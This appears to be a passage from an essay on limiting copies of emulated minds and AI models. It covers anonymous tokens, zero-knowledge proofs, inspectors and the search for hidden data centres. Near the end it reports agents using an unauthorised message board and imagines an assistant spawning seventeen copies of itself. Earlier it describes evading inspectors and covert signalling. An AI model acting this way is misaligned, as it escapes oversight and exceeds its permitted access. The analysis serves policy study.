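Here *g* is a fixed public number, *t* is the number of the hour, and *J* is 0, 1 or 2, depending on which of its three tokens the copy spends. The arithmetic wraps around at a very large prime, as hours on a clock wrap around at twelve, so the results look random. The scheme reserves a block of eight numbers for each hour, the smallest block its rules allow for three tokens. In hour 100 the lawyer's copies use 800, 801 and 802 for 8*t* + *J*, and in hour 101 they use 808, 809 and 810. Without the seed, nobody can tell that any two of the six resulting serial numbers came from the same dispenser.

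A fourth copy has no fourth value of *J* to use, so it has to repeat a serial number. The database shows the repeat, and the tags then reveal whose token it was. Each tag is:

E = P × M^R

*P* is the lawyer's public key, which identifies her, and *M* is a secret mask calculated from the seed, the hour and *J*. One tag reveals nothing, because the mask hides the key. Two tags from the same token share a mask but have different values of *R*, which is enough to work out both the key and the mask. In a simplified version with ordinary numbers, suppose her identity is 40, the mask is 7 and the tag is 40 + 7*R*. The tag is 54 when *R* is 2 and 75 when *R* is 5. The tags differ by 21 and the values of *R* differ by 3, so the mask is 21 / 3 = 7 and her identity is 54 − 2 × 7 = 40.

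Chips that check the database before starting a copy prevent the fourth one from running. If they only compare records later, the fourth copy runs until somebody notices, and the agency then learns whose it was.

To spend a token, a copy has to raise large numbers to large powers 35 times, which should take an ordinary computer well under a second. An earlier scheme, which allowed only one token per period, needed more than 1,400 such operations to limit a cheater's chance of success to about one in a million.

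### Honest mistakes and stolen keys

An emulation could easily reuse a token by accident. Suppose a copy of the lawyer spends one at 9:00 and crashes at 9:20, and the host restores her from a backup made at 8:55. She does not remember spending the token, so she spends it again, which exposes her. Two copies that lose contact might also pick the same value of *J*.

Camenisch and colleagues foresaw this for sensors that reset and forget what they have sent, and added what they call glitch protection. The agency chooses how many repeats to forgive, say five a year. It still sees each repeat and can tell that all five came from one dispenser, but it learns whose dispenser it is only if there is a sixth. A cheat could use five repeats at the end of December and five more in January, so a more demanding version counts repeats over any run of consecutive periods.

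The host also must not control the clock. If chips accepted two different hour numbers during the same hour, each mind would get six tokens instead of three. If somebody tricked honest copies into using one hour number twice, their tokens would look like repeats and reveal who they were.

Theft is harder to handle fairly. If the mind file contains the secret key, a thief who takes the file gets the tokens as well. His copies will eventually use the same token as one of the victim's, which at least warns her that somebody has stolen her mind. But the repeated token reveals her identity, not the thief's. One optional extension would then let the agency work out every serial number from all her dispensers, past and future, and reconstruct where and when her copies ran. Another lets it cancel a dispenser, which would stop all her copies, including those that had done nothing wrong. With a cap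 of three, it would be better to refuse the fourth copy and leave the other three running.

An hourly token also wastes computing power when a copy pauses after ten minutes. *Efficient Anonymous Yet Authorized and Bounded Use of Clouds* describes a scheme that lets cloud customers reclaim unused allowance without revealing their pattern of use, and emulations could receive similar refunds. To cap subjective time instead of copies, the regime could have each token authorize a fixed amount of computation.

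### Where the tokens need trusted hardware

The mathematics limits only the number of tokens, so a chip could still run a mind that has no token, or run two minds on one token. Preventing this requires hardware that won't run a mind without a token and an approved emulator that ties each token to a single copy, and the host must be unable to tamper with either. The guarantee that Camenisch and colleagues prove also assumes honest verifiers. A chip under the host's control could accept a token without reporting it, and the next chip would then accept the same token.

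A tamper-resistant guarantee processor of the FlexHEG kind could act as the verifier, though no finished device exists. Petrie and colleagues intend such devices to replace a trusted third party. The devices would combine detailed records from many chips and publish only a summary, such as "less than X". That would suit a copy cap, since a site could report that it ran no more than its licensed number of minds without disclosing anything else.

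Registration is a weakness that better chips would not fix. The scheme limits how many tokens each dispenser gives out, but it cannot detect whether two dispensers belong to the same person. A host who wants six copies of a lawyer could alter a few of the lawyer's memories, give the altered version a new name and register it as a new mind. The agency would then have to decide whether this version still counts as a copy, which depends on the legal definition.

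Registering people at the brain scanner might be easier. Today's methods destroy the brain, so each brain can yield only one complete scan. The agency could issue one dispenser per certified scan and refuse any mind without a certificate. Bribed clinics would remain a problem, as would emulations older than the scheme. With a cap on all running copies, the agency doesn't need to know whose copies they are and only has to limit the total number of dispensers. If it issues a million, at most three million copies can run on hardware that requires tokens.

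Even when the system works as intended, it hides the lawyer only among the other registered minds. If her firm employs only one emulation, anyone who sees a token spent on the firm's computers knows it is hers.

### What each method reveals, and to whom

Several other methods could also keep a mind private. None of them covers hardware that nobody has listed.

| Method | What others learn if it works | Whom people have to trust |
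|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tokens | How many tokens each site spends each hour | The makers of the chips that demand tokens, and the agency that registers minds |
| Zero-knowledge proof of the whole computation | That the declared program ran correctly | Whoever wrote the statement to be proved |
| Information barrier: a sealed instrument reads the mind and shows a green or red light | One yes or no per inspection | Whoever built the instrument, and whoever has had it since |
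| Masked comparison, as proposed for nuclear warheads | Nothing more if two items match; the differences if they do not | Whoever vouches for the reference item |
| Digital inspector that reports and then forgets | The report | The inspector, and the machine it runs on |
| Joint team of emulated inspectors | Short public messages | Each state trusts its own inspectors; everyone else has to trust the team |

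### Proving the whole computation

In principle, a host could prove that an approved emulator took a registered mind from one state to the next without revealing either state. Nobody would have to trust the chip's own record of that run. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that such proofs give assurance only about a precisely specified computation. Even a perfect proof of that run would not rule out a second copy on another machine, so inspectors would still have to account for the site's other chip-hours.

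The obstacle today is the computing time needed to make the proofs, and the best evidence comes from language models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves which text a model produced from a given prompt. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens (pieces of text) takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Across the tests, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

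If an emulated mind had the same overhead, proving everything it did while running on 1,000 chips would require another 41,000 to 50,000 chips. If hardware accounts for half of the lawyer's $60 a day, the proofs would add $1,230 to $1,500 a day. Proving one randomly chosen minute in a thousand would add 4% to 5% to the hardware bill, but would leave the other 999 minutes unproven.

Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. He calculates that about 20,000 of them could leak a secret model's weights, which makes them unsuitable for a private mind. He also describes FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic that hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion parameters, but by default each of its proofs checks only one token of output. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, needed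 388 seconds to prove one use of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method records a commitment to the whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, then opens only one path through the network for checking. This takes far less computation, but the verifier sees the activity and weights along that path, which in an emulation would be a small piece of the person's brain.

These systems also need exact arithmetic, because rounding differences can spoil a re-run. Solberg avoided those differences by rebuilding the model using whole numbers. The new version picks the same next token as the original 86% of the time, so converting an existing emulation this way might produce a slightly different person. An emulator designed around whole numbers from the start would not need converting.

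### Comparing warheads without looking at them

Nuclear inspectors must similarly confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Most proposals rely on an information barrier, a sealed instrument that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012), in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explain why both sides find this hard to accept. The host wants to be sure that the instrument leaks nothing, while the inspector wants to be sure that it works as designed, even though the host has probably been storing it. An instrument that read emulated minds to count copies would raise both concerns.

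Their alternative never records the secret. In their example, Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to convince Bob that both contain the same number, without telling him the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, she picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles. If each bag holds 30 marbles and each bucket already held 412, he finds 442 in both. He knows that the bags match, but he cannot work out the 30 because he never learned the 412.

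For warheads, neutrons passing through the object replace the marbles. In the version Glaser (2015) presented, the host secretly loads two sets of detectors with the negative of the image that a genuine warhead would produce. The inspector then randomly assigns one set to a reference warhead and the other to the warhead being tested. If both warheads are genuine, the image and negative cancel out on each. A host with a fake could load one set to match it, but would have to guess which set the inspector will use on the fake. The chance of guessing right is one in two for a single round and one in 32 for five rounds in a row. Glaser puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. In the 2012 simulations, a related design detected the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, a team led by Sébastien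 Philippe of Princeton later showed that it could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them.

This method tests whether two things match, so it cannot count running copies. As it stands, it also could not safely catch edited minds at registration. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), the journal version of the proposal, suggests that similar techniques could compare personal or confidential data without measuring it. But the warhead method keeps its secret only when the two items match, and otherwise shows where they differ. An honest host's warheads match, but an honest newcomer to a registry of minds matches nobody, so her data would leak. Registration would need a method that gives only a yes or no, and that still works if a host renumbers the lawyer's neurons, which rearranges her whole file without changing her.

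### Inspectors who forget

Bostrom and Shulman suggest sending in a digital mind as the inspector. It would have full access to a private computer, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Unlike a token, such an inspector could use judgement. It might recognise an edited lawyer or notice two minds running on one token.

They add that the inspector's source code could be open, so that anyone could check how it works. That is reasonable for an artificial inspector, but if the inspector were a human emulation, publishing everything needed to check her would mean publishing her mind file, and anybody could then run as many copies of her as they liked. Open code also lets a dishonest host test disguises for a farm by running the inspector privately until one gets past it. If the real inspection runs on the host's own machine, he might rewind the inspector after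 a bad report and try again. The inspection therefore needs hardware that neither side can tamper with, as the tokens do.

Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography may make some things easier to hide. An emulation running inside an obfuscated program, as in Christiano's design, would look like noise even to an inspector with full access. The inspector could treat every large unreadable program as a violation, but that would outlaw one of the few defences an emulation might have against her host.

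Rival states would also worry about who built the inspector. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem with "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce an agreement. Two states could build a bot together, but the less skilled state might miss a flaw that the other had hidden in it. Bostrom and Shulman propose that the less skilled state design the bot and the more skilled one inspect it, which works only if the less skilled state can build a good enough bot.

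Shulman had earlier proposed that each state send its own inspectors. Copies of emulations loyal to each side would form joint teams, housed in an open-source program that protects them from tampering. They would examine the same evidence, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code. The teams would regularly revert to earlier saved versions of themselves, so they could not take what they had seen back to their own side.

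A team member who is willing to lie can leak secrets through even very short messages. If a team sends one yes or no an hour, a spy on the team who found a 256-digit binary encryption key could send it in eleven days by reporting a violation whenever the next digit was a one. Returning her to a saved state would not reliably stop her, because she could look up the key again and use the clock to work out which digit to send next. But about half of her reports would be false alarms, and her colleagues, who see the same evidence, would soon notice.

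The arrangement gives each state someone it trusts inside the other's computers. The lawyer has no inspector of her own on the team, and every member can read her mind throughout the visit.

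## Unregistered hardware and hidden emulation farms

Tokens, meters and site inspections work only on registered machines, so a regime also has to estimate how much unregistered hardware exists and search for it. AI researchers face the same task with undeclared data centres, and some have begun to publish estimates of the chance of finding them. The chances look fairly good for sites that draw 10 megawatts or more and much worse for smaller ones.

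### Where uncontrolled computing power could come from

| Source | Quantity that matters | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold before the rules | How many still work and nobody has declared | Sales records, compulsory declarations, former staff |
| Smuggled chips | How many arrive each year and how long they last | Trackers in shipments, failed location checks, payments |
| Consumer devices | Whether one device can hold a mind | Very little |
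| Hijacked machines | How many closely linked machines a thief controls at once | Unexplained bills, busy chips with no job assigned |
| New factories | Chips made each year | Orders for chip-making machines, construction, electricity use |
| States outside the regime | Their stock of chips and how fast it grows | Trade records, satellite images, spies |

Old chips would be the largest problem at first. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million to China and the other 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use these figures and expect that more work would trace many of the 3.36 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest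 hidden cluster. If those million chips were all H100s, they could hold 1,600 emulations at 625 chips each, or about 55,000 copies of the $60-a-day contract lawyer at 18 chips each.

Smuggling would add to that stock. American officials have hidden location trackers in some chip shipments, according to two unnamed people cited in OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*. They tracked only shipments already under investigation, so they can use the trackers to find smuggling routes but not to measure how many chips are smuggled overall.

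Home computers matter little as long as a mind needs a lot of memory. The least demanding mind in the 2008 estimates takes up 50 terabytes, which a home user would have to keep on disks. At 10 gigabytes a second, reading all of it once takes about 83 minutes. If the emulator had to do this for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, one subjective second would take about a year and seven months. But if a home computer could hold a mind in fast memory, inspectors would have hundreds of millions of places to look. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, but warn that better hardware will let people do more with them.

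A thief who hijacked thousands of home computers would have enough total memory for an emulated mind, but internet delays would make the mind run very slowly. Stolen time on a data centre's accelerators would be more useful because fast links connect them. The data centre's owner has good reason to look for such theft, since she pays for the electricity and cannot sell the stolen time to anyone else.

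Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such factories are too large and complex. Secret production would become feasible if less advanced chips could run an emulated mind. Even then, they expect the factory to be larger and easier to find than the sites it supplied.

### What a farm's size gives away

The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 1 kilowatt per accelerator, which is lower than the 1.4 kilowatts assumed earlier. The last column applies to sites that nobody has tried to disguise.

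| Accelerators | Power | Copies of the $60-a-day lawyer | What an investigator might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 GW | 55,000 | A vast site with its own power lines, plain in satellite images |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 550 | Cooling equipment far too large for the building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 55 | High, steady consumption in the electricity company's records |
| 100 | 100 kW | 5 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
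| 1 | 1 kW | 0 | Nothing from outside the house |

Epoch AI estimates how much power large data centers use by counting and measuring the cooling fans visible in satellite and aerial photographs. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that the true cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it. Analysts find sites through news, permits and existing lists, so they may never hear of an obscure one. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that Epoch AI had traced only 15% of frontier chips to particular buildings, although the project was looking only for large facilities and had no power to demand records.

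Sites below about 10 megawatts are harder to find because their cooling equipment is less distinctive. A 10-megawatt site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its computers would fit in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software for detecting data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

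Heat itself is another clue. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, which advertises the company's heat-sensing satellites, claims that heat from chillers and substations, measured from orbit, shows when a data centre has started operating. The intended customers are investors who already know the site's location, and monitoring a known site is easier than finding an unknown one.

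Putting a data center underwater can hide its heat but makes its construction more conspicuous. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) thought heat sensors were unlikely to find a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed except in shallow, calm water, and that microphones would be only slightly better. Investigators would do better to watch the shipyards that can build pressure vessels and the world's 60 or so cable-laying ships, of which perhaps 20 to 30 can lay the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites a less likely way to cheat than underground sites or sites disguised as ordinary industry.

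Electricity records can reveal smaller sites than satellite images can. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while computers running around the clock draw high, nearly constant power. But so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories, and a 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. A single copy of the lawyer, drawing up to 25 kilowatts, could use as much electricity as about 25 average American homes. That would stand out on a household bill but not on a supermarket's. The method also needs the electricity company's help, which a government hiding its own farm would not allow.

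Searching house by house with radio equipment would be no substitute. *Emission Security*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering, describes the vans that Britain used from the 1960s to catch people watching television without a licence. The vans picked up stray radio signals from the sets' tuning circuits. Computers give off stray signals too, but so many homes have a computer that detecting one would not show that anyone was hiding an emulation farm. Another device finds hidden electronics by bouncing a weak radio signal off them, but it has a range of only a few feet and is little help when other electronic equipment is nearby.

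### Purchases, staff and informants

Investigators can also trace a farm through its spending and staff, since it needs chips, transformers, cooling equipment and people to repair them. Teague and colleagues cite a Meta training run on 16,384 H100s that was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, an emulation on 625 accelerators would be interrupted about every three and a half days, and one on 18 about every four months. The larger farm would need regular visits from technicians, any of whom might reveal it.

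Suppose each employee who knows about the farm independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 50 such employees, the chance of at least one report that year is 64%, but with five it is under 10%. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblower programmes depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and loyalty may be strong in a state project. They also note that under nuclear agreements, inspectors may presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. A tip about a building can therefore be useful even if the government keeps inspectors out.

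In a scenario called Plan A, written by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and trace existing chips through the records of manufacturers and their customers. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5% of the chips. In a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, the group also estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence.

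For today's 20.2 million chips, that range is about 20,000 to 283,000 accelerators. They could hold 32 to 450 emulations at 625 chips each, or 1,100 to 15,700 copies of the lawyer. The estimates come from a model rather than a trial, and they assume that the American side does its job well. The group says its members' intuitions differed and its uncertainty is still substantial. Koopmanschap and Barten, who are more cautious, think that a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 with full confidence.

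One commenter on the post worried that the secret project could run at least 1.5 million brains, assuming it had the median estimate of 1.5 million H100s and each brain needed one petaFLOP/s (10¹⁵ operations a second). The chip estimate does not account for the chance of detection. The commenter's calculation also covers only processing speed, and if each brain needs 50 terabytes of memory, the same chips have enough fast memory for only 2,400 brains.

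### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

Cryptocurrency mining is one case in which a powerful government has forbidden a profitable use of computers. Miners compete to solve numerical puzzles for a reward, and electricity is one of their main costs. In May and June 2021, Chinese authorities began closing Bitcoin mines across the country.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance publishes the best-known estimates of where Bitcoin mining takes place. It estimated China's share at about three quarters in September 2019 and a little under half by spring 2021. The estimate fell to zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to about 22% in September. In January 2022 China still had about 21%, second only to the United States.

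These figures are less reliable than they look. The centre gets them from mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards. The pools that supply data cover only a minority of the world's mining, and the centre assumes that other miners are spread across countries in the same way. The pools locate their members by internet address, which a miner can change by routing traffic through another country. Nobody could have rebuilt a fifth of the world's mining capacity in a month, and the centre thought it likely that many miners had kept working and hidden their location until they felt safer.

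A separate measurement suggests that the ban did shut down many machines at first. The Bitcoin network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate from how quickly the network solves the puzzles, roughly halved between May and early July 2021. It had recovered by the end of the year, mostly outside China. So the ban moved much of the industry abroad and failed to eliminate the rest, even though the Chinese state has extensive control over the country's electricity supply.

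A ban on emulation farms might work better than a ban on Bitcoin mining while an emulated mind needs hundreds of linked accelerators, because a mining machine can run alone in a shed. However, the authorities would have no public total of emulation activity to check against, as they do for Bitcoin. If Bitcoin miners seem to disappear from one country but the network's total computing power does not fall, they must be running somewhere.

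Some miners steal their electricity, usually by bypassing the meter. Malaysia's energy ministry said in November 2025 that the national electricity company had lost about $1.1 billion this way since 2020 and had identified nearly 14,000 premises. These are the company's own figures, and the number of sites it missed is unknown. Still, they show that thousands of small computing sites can operate in a country even when the electricity company is looking for them and has a financial reason to find them. The company can detect theft by comparing the power it sends to a neighbourhood with the total on the neighbourhood's meters, but this method would not reveal an emulation farm that pays for its electricity.

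### If processor time is easy to steal

Theft of computing time could matter far more in a world with emulations. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the technology's danger is closely tied to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if that time is easy to steal.

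Theft might be very dangerous because each break-in gives a gang of emulated hackers room to run more hackers, who can break into more machines. A gang that has to rent its computers can grow only as fast as its income. If 100 emulated hackers captured enough hardware in a week to run another 100, and every later copy was equally successful, there would be more than 100,000 of them after ten weeks. This is a worst case, because the hackers would take the easiest targets first and the owners would respond, but ordinary criminals cannot multiply like this at all.

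Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation seems safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also tentatively favour publishing the technology openly, which seems safer than secrecy if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. Early arrival would also help enforce a copy cap, because each mind needs a bigger site when processors are slow, as the table of farm sizes shows, and bigger sites are easier to find.

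Secure ownership stops outsiders from filling a data centre with stolen minds, but a copy cap also has to restrain the data centre's owner. Good computer security protects the owner from inspectors as well as thieves. Eckersley and Sandberg's condition could therefore be fully met while owners ran as many copies as they could afford.

### A state that allows unrestricted copying

A government can run emulations openly if it never joins the regime. Shulman argued that regulation might impose large economic costs on countries that adopt it. He thought an emulation economy might double in weeks, so a major advantage in productivity or growth could quickly give one country most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries might then drop their own limits to keep up. If they did not, the leading country might spread its values by force or disarm them.

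Part of the advantage he expected would come from experimenting on copies. A state could train thousands or millions of copies of one worker in different ways, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. A country that allowed only three copies of each mind could do almost none of this.

Shulman also thought that such a state might be more willing to go to war. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by provoking a retaliation that would kill 90% of its own population. Ordinary people would consider those losses catastrophic, but emulations that already accept deletion as routine, and whose dead comrades can be replaced from saved files, might find them acceptable. He concluded that competition would favour groups of such emulations unless some form of global governance prevented it.

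This argument depends heavily on the speed of growth. Suppose a state outside the regime starts with 1% of the world economy while the rest of the world grows at 3% a year. If the state's economy doubles every month, it overtakes the rest of the world combined in under seven months. If it doubles every year, that takes about seven years, which leaves time for negotiation, sanctions or a change in the rules.

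Hardware may limit that growth. Once the state is using all its existing chips, its emulated population can grow only as fast as its stock of hardware, apart from gains in efficiency. A small country without chip factories would have to buy from companies in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere, whose governments could block the sales. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger against a regime that leaves out a country that has its own chip industry or could quickly build one with emulated engineers.

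How much rivals gain by refusing a limit also depends on the type of limit. A country loses little by banning the copying of people without their consent, as long as enough workers are willing to be copied, so its rivals gain little by refusing the ban. A cap on copies that keeps wages high does so by leaving profitable work undone, and a rival that does that work grows faster.

### How many hidden copies each purpose can tolerate

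In the invented market, every ten extra lawyers lower the daily wage by $1. A hundred hidden copies, a tenth of the number of human lawyers, would lower the wage from $400 to $390, or by 2.5%. The table applies the same ratio to a workforce of 165 million, about the size of America's.

| Purpose of the limit | Hidden copies that would matter | Accelerators, at 18 per copy |
|---|---|---|
| Protect one person from theft or torture | 1 | 18 |
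| Keep the fall in 1,000 lawyers' pay below 2.5% | 100 | 1,800 |
| Keep the fall in pay across a workforce of 165 million below 2.5% | 16.5 million | 297 million |

The last row requires nearly 15 times as many chips as now exist. The 15,700 lawyers at the top of the range derived from Plan A could ruin one small profession, but would hardly affect wages in general. A small hidden population would therefore defeat a rule against abuse but barely weaken a cap meant to protect wages. That would change if software improved enough for a mind to fit on an ordinary home computer.

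Protecting wages is also easier than preventing torture, because hidden copies that compete for work have to sell it, while a torturer has no customers for a regulator to question. Four thousand emulated lawyers would need clients, invoices and bank accounts, and a regulator could require firms to show that the emulations they hire have a licence. These checks would miss some sales, since a firm might still buy drafts that it believes came from ordinary AI.

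Hiding one worker would not pay well at present either. Eighteen H100s cost about $560,000 at 2025 prices. Suppose a cap of 500 licensed copies has kept the wage at $350 a day. A hidden copy who earned that wage and spent $30 a day on electricity would need nearly five years to pay for her chips. Cheaper hardware would shorten that time, and higher wages under the cap would increase the gain from breaking it. Someone who steals a mind out of cruelty or to extract a secret doesn't need to make a profit.

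Large hidden workforces are also more likely to be discovered. At five copies in each 100-kilowatt container, 4,400 lawyers would fill 880 containers. If the authorities had a 1% chance of finding each container in a year, they would expect to find about nine, and the chance of finding none would be roughly one in 7,000. They would learn that the cap was failing, even though 99% of the containers were still running. A single container holding one kidnapped lawyer would have a 99% chance of going undetected for the year.

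A secret state project falls somewhere between these cases. If each copy needs 18 accelerators, 1.5 million of them could hold about 83,000 copies. That is too few to noticeably change wages in a large country, but that many copies of an outstanding weapons engineer might alarm rival states. How many copies would matter depends on what they could invent, which nobody can estimate well.

Governments would have to decide how many missed copies they could accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1963, when they argued over how many inspections a ban on nuclear tests would require. According to War on the Rocks, neither side's number came from a technical expert; each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.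 An agreement on emulations might similarly cover only sites above 10 megawatts, which could protect wages for a while but would give almost no protection to a person whose mind file had already been stolen.

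## Capping how many copies of an AI model run at once

Trained AI models are the closest thing we have to copied minds. A company can load one model on thousands of machines and give each copy a different job, much as an employer might with the emulated contract lawyer. Governments and researchers have tried or proposed several tools that could limit this, but none of the laws described below sets a maximum number of copies.

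### What counts as one copy

A model's weights are loaded into the memory of one or more accelerators, and because the weights don't change during use, one loaded set can serve many users at once. The accelerators read the weights and calculate the next token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) for dozens of conversations in the same pass. The output of each conversation is called a stream. A stream may come from a chat with a person or from an agent, a model that works through a task by itself using tools such as a web browser.

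Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to get its owner faster internet. The legal question is whether there are then eighteen agents or one. Suppose a provider loads a model on 100 groups of eight accelerators, and each group runs 300 streams. Of the 30,000 streams, 12,000 are separate chats and 18,000 belong to 1,000 swarms of eighteen agents. The total is 30,000 if each agent in a swarm counts separately, but 13,000 if each swarm counts as one.

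| Unit | Number running | How the provider could get around a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Set of weights in memory | 100 | Run more streams from each set |
| Stream | 30,000 | Run each stream faster, or give it several jobs in turn |
| Chat or agent, with a swarm counted as one | 13,000 | Describe more of the work as swarms |

Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to deter AI agents, so they would count agents by their goals. They compare two copies to identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna for Betty's crime will not deter Betty. If both care only that one of them succeeds, the law has to punish both. But nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

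Philosophers disagree about the unit for a different reason, because they want to know what in an AI system could be a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews candidates discussed by David Chalmers. He rejects the model itself, partly because it does not change during a conversation. A particular piece of hardware also fits badly, since no single machine corresponds to one conversation. That leaves either the model as it runs on one conversation or the whole thread, which could remain the same individual even if the provider switched models partway through. Chalmers proposes the thread, and the paper argues against him. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers how accelerators interweave the calculations for many chats. He finds it coherent to say that a cluster holds many minds, or at most one, and sees no clear way to decide. An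 ordinary user may recognise Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, from its behaviour without answering any of these questions, as *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes, but a regulator could hardly count copies that way.

A cap meant to limit how much work the copies do can leave the question of minds open. The stream is probably the most practical unit for such a cap, because the provider can measure the computing power each stream uses. But limiting the number of streams has the same gap as limiting the number of emulations, because fewer copies running faster can do the same amount of work. For example, 1,000 streams at 500 tokens a second produce as much text as 10,000 streams at 50.

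### How many streams fit on one accelerator

To produce one token, a model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses. (A parameter is one of the numbers that make up the weights.) Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and engineers call those the active ones. The number of streams is then roughly:

streams = usable operations per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per stream)

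A model with 70 billion active parameters needs 7 × 10¹² operations a second to run one stream at 50 tokens a second. An H100 that delivers 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, or 30% of its peak, can run about 43 such streams. The same chip could run about 430 streams of a model a tenth the size. A cap on computing power would therefore allow ten times as many copies once a developer made that smaller model do the job equally well.

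The formula covers only the arithmetic for writing text. Its first omission is the time needed to fetch the weights. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) explains that a model running on a laptop reads all its weights from memory at each step. At one byte per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 70 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so one pass takes 21 milliseconds and no stream can reach 50 tokens a second, even if it is the only one on the chip. Sharing the chip raises total output, because one read of the weights serves every stream in the batch.

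Memory is a tighter limit than arithmetic for agents that work on one task for a long time. The chip stores a small record of every token an agent has read or written, to avoid processing the earlier text again. Suppose each record takes 0.3 megabytes. An agent with 100,000 tokens of history then needs 30 gigabytes. Eight linked H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights leave 570 free, so only 19 such agents fit, although the chips could do the arithmetic for about 340. Some newer designs need less memory. In the Qwen3.5 models, according to *Breaking the Space Barrier*, three out of four layers keep a record of fixed size instead of one that grows with the text. If this model did the same, nearly four times as many agents might fit.

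Agents also read, and processing a token of new input takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. An agent that reads ten tokens of files for each token it writes therefore does about eleven times as much arithmetic as it would for writing alone. But agents are often idle while they wait for a program to finish or a web page to load, which lowers their average computing use. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

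| Assumption | Streams per H100 |
|---|---|
| 70 billion active parameters, writing constantly | 43 |
| 7 billion active parameters | 430 |
| Each agent reads ten new tokens for every one it writes | 4 |
| Each agent holds 100,000 tokens of history in memory | 2 |
| Each agent is idle three quarters of the time | 171 |

So even an inspector who knew exactly which model a site was running could misjudge the number of copies by a factor of ten or more, unless she also knew what the copies were doing.

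### How many run now

In September 2026, Anthropic published a count of the AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 were running at any one time in August. That figure excludes customers' use of Claude. If the agents resembled the imaginary 70-billion-parameter model, they would need about 700 H100s for the arithmetic alone, and about 12,600 if each held 100,000 tokens of history. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so these H100 estimates only give a sense of scale.

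METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident at OpenAI. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board over one week in July. That is a total for the week, so fewer may have been running at once.

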